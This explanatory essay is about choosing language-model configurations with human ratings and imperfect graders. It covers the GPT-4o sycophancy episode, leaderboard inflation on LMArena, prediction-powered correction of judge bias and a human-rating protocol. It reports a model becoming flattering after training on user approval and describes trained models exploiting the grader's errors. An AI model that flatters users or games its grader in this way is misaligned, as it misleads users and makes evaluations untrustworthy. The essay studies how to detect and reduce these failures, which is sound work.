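OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first explained the problem as the result of relying too heavily on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The company trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately,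 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Three kinds of evidence were available before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. None of them measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
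- Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style.

OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the update, but later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment on new models.

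User approval influenced both the training and the launch decision, so users were a shared grader. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, which then appears as an improvement in the A/B test.

The case fits less closely in other respects. The ratings were one reward signal among several, and OpenAI describes its account of the causes as an early assessment. OpenAI used the A/B test to decide whether to launch one finished update, and doesn't say that it used such tests to choose training settings. It published no figures from the test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users favoured the new model. User feedback also helped reveal the problem within days of the launch. The same population can apparently approve of single responses and still object to the behaviour once many people have used the model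 for a weekend.

This episode shows that the failure can happen in a product with 500 million weekly users, but not how often it happens. OpenAI investigated because the flattery was conspicuous, and a subtler bias might never have led to a public explanation. It is also unclear whether a separate grader would have caught the problem. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' ratings, but they missed it because nobody had designed one to look for it. The expert testers came closest, noticing the symptoms but not identifying sycophancy as the cause.

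### Choosing a model by public vote

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the resulting ratings. Developers can test unreleased models there under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 such models from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

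Singh and colleagues argue that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best gets an inflated rating. To test this, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error on the identical copies overlap. They are right that the gap is unremarkable. If the published margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But choosing the top scorer favors models that scored high by chance. With margins that wide, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

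The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants according to their summary, but about 50 points from 20 according to their main text. Arena objects that any such figure depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, equivalent to winning 51.6% of comparisons against an equally good model. It adds that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive after release. If a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena's May 2025 policy marks the released model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

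New votes remove the random error that helped the winning variant, but not the errors that voters share. If voters on the site overrate cheerful or heavily formatted responses, a developer who tests 27 variants can find the one whose responses have the most of these traits, and its rating will hold up after release.

The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences", that is a good thing. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two different versions gives this some support. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the test probably did identify a version that voters like better. The votes don't show whether that version is better for people who never visit the site.

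When a developer trains on the crowd's votes, the crowd grades both the training data and the evaluation. LMArena gives developers up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models, and offers data to those who want to improve their models. To estimate the value of LMArena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. They tested the model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose prompts come from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the gain could come from familiarity with the kinds of prompts people enter.

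A direct test would have people from outside the site compare the variant that won the private vote with the variants that lost. Only the developers could run this test now, because they don't have to release the losing variants.

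## How many human labels are needed, and how to use them

The number of human labels needed to choose between two configurations depends mainly on how close they are. Suppose people see both configurations' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. With $n$ ratings, chance moves the win rate by a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed win rate has to be 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. If $\Delta$ is the true win rate's distance from 50%, then

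$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.5}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1.96}{\Delta^2}$$

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula, of which this is the simplest case.

Two win rates from Prolific's study show how widely the required number of ratings can vary. If the true rate is 66.4%, about 73 ratings are enough. If it is 52.1%, about 4,450 are needed. At one minute per rating, the first takes just over an hour and the second about 74 hours. These counts exclude ties. People called about a fifth of the comparisons between Prolific's top two models a tie, and at that rate, getting 4,450 decisive ratings would mean collecting about 5,600 in total. The 119 decisive ratings Prolific collected for that pair were enough to reliably detect only a true win rate of about 63% or more.

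The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent. When twenty people rate responses to the same prompt, the developer learns a lot about that prompt but little about others, so 1,000 ratings on 50 prompts are less informative than 1,000 ratings on 1,000 prompts.

Comparing two configurations directly takes far fewer ratings than comparing each with a baseline. The two made-up configurations from earlier truly beat the baseline on 62% and 58% of prompts. Telling those rates apart takes about 2,350 ratings each, or 4,700 in total, if the two sets of ratings are independent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better configuration would win about 54.2% of direct comparisons, and detecting that takes about 1,130 ratings.

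### Discarding poor configurations with a grader

Even with direct comparisons, human ratings cost too much to use on every configuration in a search. But most configurations in a wide search are clearly worse than the best, and an imperfect grader can often eliminate them.

How many configurations the grader can safely eliminate depends on how much its systematic error varies between them. Suppose this error differs by at most $b$ points between any two configurations. If random error is negligible, a configuration that scores more than $b$ points below the leader must truly be worse than the leader. In the made-up example, the grader overrates one configuration by 7 points and the other by 1, so a shortlist has to include every configuration within 6 points of the top score. Human labels are most useful for comparing configurations inside that margin, because the grader's scores can't determine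 their order.

The margin can be very wide when the shared grader scores the checkpoints, because training increases that grader's error. In the earlier five-checkpoint example, a shortlist of the two highest scorers would contain only checkpoints 4 and 5. Perfect human judges would pick checkpoint 4, with a reference score of 1.35, and never see checkpoint 2, which scored 1.78. A separate grader reduces this risk. The developer can also shortlist the best-scoring configuration at each of several distances from the starting model, so that at least one finalist has had less opportunity to exploit the grader.

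Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, used staged elimination to choose among 4,480 ways of setting up a language-model judge. They tested every set-up on a ninth of their human-labelled comparisons, then the best third of the set-ups on a third of the comparisons, and finally the best ninth of the set-ups on all the comparisons. This takes a third of the judge verdicts needed to test every set-up on every comparison. Every stage used human labels because they already existed and could score any judge. In preference training, a newly trained model writes new responses that need new labels, so it makes more sense to use a grader for the early stages and people for the last.

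Salinas and colleagues' results also suggest that a grader should at least agree with people more often than a rule that always picks the longer response. With the prompt they used, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters agreed with people no more often than this rule did.

### Correcting the grader with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines the grader's labels with human labels. The grader judges many responses and people judge a few. The developer uses the human labels to measure the grader's average error and remove it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops the method for statistics in general, using predictions from any machine-learning model.

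To estimate one configuration's win rate over a baseline, let $G$ be 1 when the grader prefers the configuration's response and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be the same for a human rater. The grader judges $N$ prompts. On a separate random sample of $n$ prompts, both the grader and a person judge. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - G_i)$$

The first term is the grader's win rate, and the second is the average human-minus-grader difference. If the grader is too generous by 7 points, the second term averages −7 points, so the estimate is right on average however biased the grader is. Its variance is

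$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-G)}{n}$$

Adding more grader verdicts shrinks only the first part. The second part depends on the number of human labels and on how often the grader and the human raters disagree.

Suppose the grader prefers a configuration on 65% of 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, the grader prefers it on 67% and people prefer it on 60%. The correction is −7 points, which lowers the estimate from 65% to 58%.

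If the grader and the human raters disagree on a quarter of prompts, adding the 10,000 grader verdicts does not reduce the uncertainty. The standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 human labels alone, because estimating the grader's error is as hard as estimating the win rate directly.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the grader:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H + \lambda\,(\bar G_{N} - \bar G_{n})$$

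Here $\bar H$ is the human win rate on the labelled prompts, and $\bar G_N$ and $\bar G_n$ are the grader's win rates on the large and small samples. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the earlier formula. The best weight in the example is about 0.47. The grader's win rate was 67% on the labelled prompts and 65% elsewhere, so the labelled prompts happened to favour the configuration, and the estimate falls from 60% to about 59.1%. Its standard error is about 1.95 points, which would take about 630 labelled prompts instead of 500 if the estimate used only human labels.

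Chen, Guo and Li show that, with many grader verdicts, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. If the two configurations are nearly equal and the grader favors neither overall, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. A grader that agrees with people on 75% of comparisons then reduces the number of labels needed by 25%, and one that agrees on 90% reduces it by 64%. At 66% agreement, about the level that Dubois and colleagues measured in *AlpacaFarm*, the reduction is only 10%.

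### Why each configuration needs its own correction

Reusing one correction for every configuration would save labels, but it assumes that the grader makes the same errors on all of them. This assumption tends to fail in preference training because some configurations learn more of the grader's taste than others. In the made-up example, applying the first configuration's 1-point correction to both would change the scores from 63% and 65% to 62% and 64%, so the worse configuration would still score higher.

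*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's score using its sensitivity (the share of correct responses it accepts) and its specificity (the share of incorrect responses it rejects). Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the test data and the human-labelled data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds similar error rates into the estimate itself, and one version lets them vary between groups of responses.

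*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests the effect of using one such correction for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject | True lead | Judge's scores, uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate corrections (PPI++) |
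|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

The shared correction made the estimates worse in both subjects, and in biology its 95% interval contained only values with the wrong sign. The method divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology this divisor was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate corrections got the direction right but overstated the lead about threefold. A small calibration sample can't fully correct for a judge this poor, and it would be sensible here to stop using it.

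The paper recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion if they clearly differ between models. The mathematics results show that an interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify using the same correction for every model.

For choosing a configuration, however, only the difference between the two errors matters:

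$$\theta_1 - \theta_2 = (\bar G_1 - \bar G_2) + \big[(\bar H_1 - \bar G_1) - (\bar H_2 - \bar G_2)\big]$$

Human labels on both configurations' responses to the same prompts give a more precise estimate of the part in square brackets when the grader tends to make the same error on both, because the shared error cancels. Comparing the two configurations directly is simpler still, because there is only one win rate to correct.

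### The factor-of-two limit

When the grader is weak, a better statistical method can't greatly reduce the number of human labels still needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, statistical correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

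The theorem assumes that each response is either right or wrong (or wins or loses), that people label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling the prompts. It also assumes that the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score $b$.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased method under these conditions has a lower variance than PPI++. PPI++ can make each human label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, so the maximum gain depends on how large $\rho^2$ can be.

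For the second part, turn each of the judge's verdicts into a calibrated probability $p$ that the response is right. Once we know $p$, the variance left in the true label is $p(1-p)$. Call its average $M$. The variance before we knew $p$ was $b(1-b)$, so the unexplained share is

$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{M}{b(1-b)}$$

A new judge that accepts each response with probability $p$ errs with probability $2p(1-p)$, or $2M$ on average. Dorner and colleagues show that if the original judge errs at least as often as the model, so does the new judge, which means $2M \ge 1-b$. Substituting gives $1-\rho^2 \ge 1/(2b)$. Each human label is therefore worth at most $2b$ labels, which can't exceed two.

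For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 100 of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, and a human label is worth 1.8 labels. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, a human label is worth only about 1.25 labels.

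High agreement alone doesn't make a judge informative. If 90% of this model's answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues also show that when a judge's agreement rate is $r$, its score for a model can be too high or too low by as much as $1-r$. At 85% agreement, each score can be off by 15 points, so uncorrected scores are sure to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

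In the experiments, the gain stayed below two on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, and raised the gain slightly above two for one moderately weaker model. The limit is also higher when the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make each label worth at most four.

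The theorem doesn't directly cover a close contest between two finalists, because the "true score" is then a win rate near 50% and almost any useful grader agrees with people more often than that. But the rule for $\rho^2$ still applies, and implies that the grader has to agree with people on more than about 85% of comparisons to save more than half of the labels. The table combines this rule with the sample-size formula, assuming a very large number of grader verdicts. The savings are approximate for the wider gaps.

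| True win rate between two configurations | Human ratings only | With a grader at 75% agreement | With a grader at 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.1% | 4,450 | 3,340 | 2,270 |
| 55% | 785 | 590 | 400 |
| 60% | 196 | 147 | 100 |
| 66.4% | 73 | 55 | 37 |

The number of human labels needed depends far more on the size of the gap to be detected than on the correction. A developer can save more labels by deciding that a 52% win rate isn't worth detecting than by using any grader.

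### Choosing which responses people judge

The factor-of-two limit assumes random sampling, so choosing more carefully which items to label may get around it. The largest savings come from classification. Okanovic and colleagues keep a running probability that each classifier is the best, and always request the label that should most reduce their uncertainty about which one is. An example on which all the classifiers agree doesn't help. In the best result across 18 collections, their method needed 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best classifier.

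This works so well because the developer can score every classifier with the same label. When a question has a definite answer, a person can establish it once and the developer can use it to check every configuration. A human preference between two written responses can't be reused this way because it gives no information about a third response.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, directly study how to choose between configurations when a cheap judge scores everything and people check selected cases. In line with Afrin and Shihab's proof, they show that the judge's scores alone can't guarantee the right choice if its errors can differ freely between configurations.

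They also show that selective checking creates its own bias. Suppose the grader is confident on 800 prompts and unsure on 200, and people would prefer the new configuration on 70% of the confident prompts and 40% of the unsure ones. The true win rate is 64%. If people check all 200 unsure prompts and a random 80 of the confident ones, the plain average of their ratings is about 49%. Weighting each rating by one over its prompt's chance of selection corrects this. Each of the 80 confident prompts then counts ten times, which brings the average back to 64%. This works only if every prompt has some chance of selection and the developer records that chance.

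According to Ao and colleagues' formula, the most useful cases to check are those where the grader's errors on the two finalists probably differ most. A bias toward length, for example, largely cancels out when both responses are long and heavily formatted, but when only one is, that bias may be the only reason the grader prefers it.

Selection can also undo an earlier calibration, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. A grader might overrate long answers to casual questions and underrate them on technical ones, so that the errors cancel in a random sample. They no longer cancel if the developer then selects mostly technical prompts. Du and colleagues' method accounts for the judge's bias when choosing comparisons. On data from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, it reduced a measure of the resulting policy's loss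 by 29.1% compared with the same design without that adjustment. However, they found that a poor model of the bias can reverse this advantage. They were also learning a reward from comparisons, not choosing between finished models.

### A two-stage protocol

A search over 50 configurations could combine these ideas as follows:

1. A separate grader scores all 50 configurations on 1,000 prompts.
2. The developer shortlists four, including at least one that has moved much less from the starting model than the top scorer.
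3. People compare the top scorer directly with each of the other three, giving 200 decisive ratings per pair.
4. If no finalist has clearly won, the closest pair gets another 585 ratings, for a total of 785.
5. Different people compare the winner with the starting model on fresh prompts.

Steps 3 and 4 take up to 1,185 decisive ratings, while comparing the top scorer with all 49 others at 785 ratings each would take about 38,500. The smaller number is enough to reliably detect a 60% win rate in the first round of ratings and 55% in the second. If the better finalist's win rate is below 55%, choosing the other one makes little difference.

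Most of the prompts should be a random sample of what users ask. The developer can add prompts on which the two graders disagree or the finalists' responses differ sharply in length or format, weighting them as described above. But the sample still needs some prompts on which the graders agree, because errors shared by both graders occur on those prompts. One rating on each of 600 prompts is usually better than three on each of 200, since new prompts average out differences between prompts as well as between raters.

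The raters should resemble the model's users and should not have labelled the training data. They should see the responses in random order without knowing which configuration produced them. Selecting raters because they agree with the grader would make their labels a weaker check on it. On technical questions, raters also need the time and means to check answers, because the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often approved convincing but wrong answers.

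The developer should fix the number of ratings in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Ao and colleagues derive confidence intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks them. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but they let the developer stop early when one configuration is clearly ahead.

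To decide when to stop training, the developer can train past the likely peak and then choose among the saved checkpoints. The shared grader is least suitable for this choice, because its score often keeps rising after quality has started to fall. A separate grader can narrow the search, and people can then compare the checkpoint it scores highest with one well before it and one well after. Closely spaced checkpoints aren't worth rating. In the earlier example, checkpoints 2 and 3 differed by only 0.08 in reference score, although KL divergence more than doubled between them. If people can't distinguish an early checkpoint from a late one, the early one is probably safer, because the model has had less time to learn errors that the raters might share.

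The final test needs fresh prompts because human labels don't prevent overtuning. If a developer uses 500 human-rated prompts to pick the highest-scoring of 20 equally good configurations, the measured win rate would exceed the true one by about 4 points on average. A fresh set of about 200 decisive ratings can confirm a true win rate of 60% over the starting model, provided the developer uses the set only once and doesn't choose another configuration if the result is disappointing.

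The same applies when the developer adds the ratings of the finalists to the next round of training data. The people who gave those ratings become part of the shared grader, so the next round of validation needs different raters.
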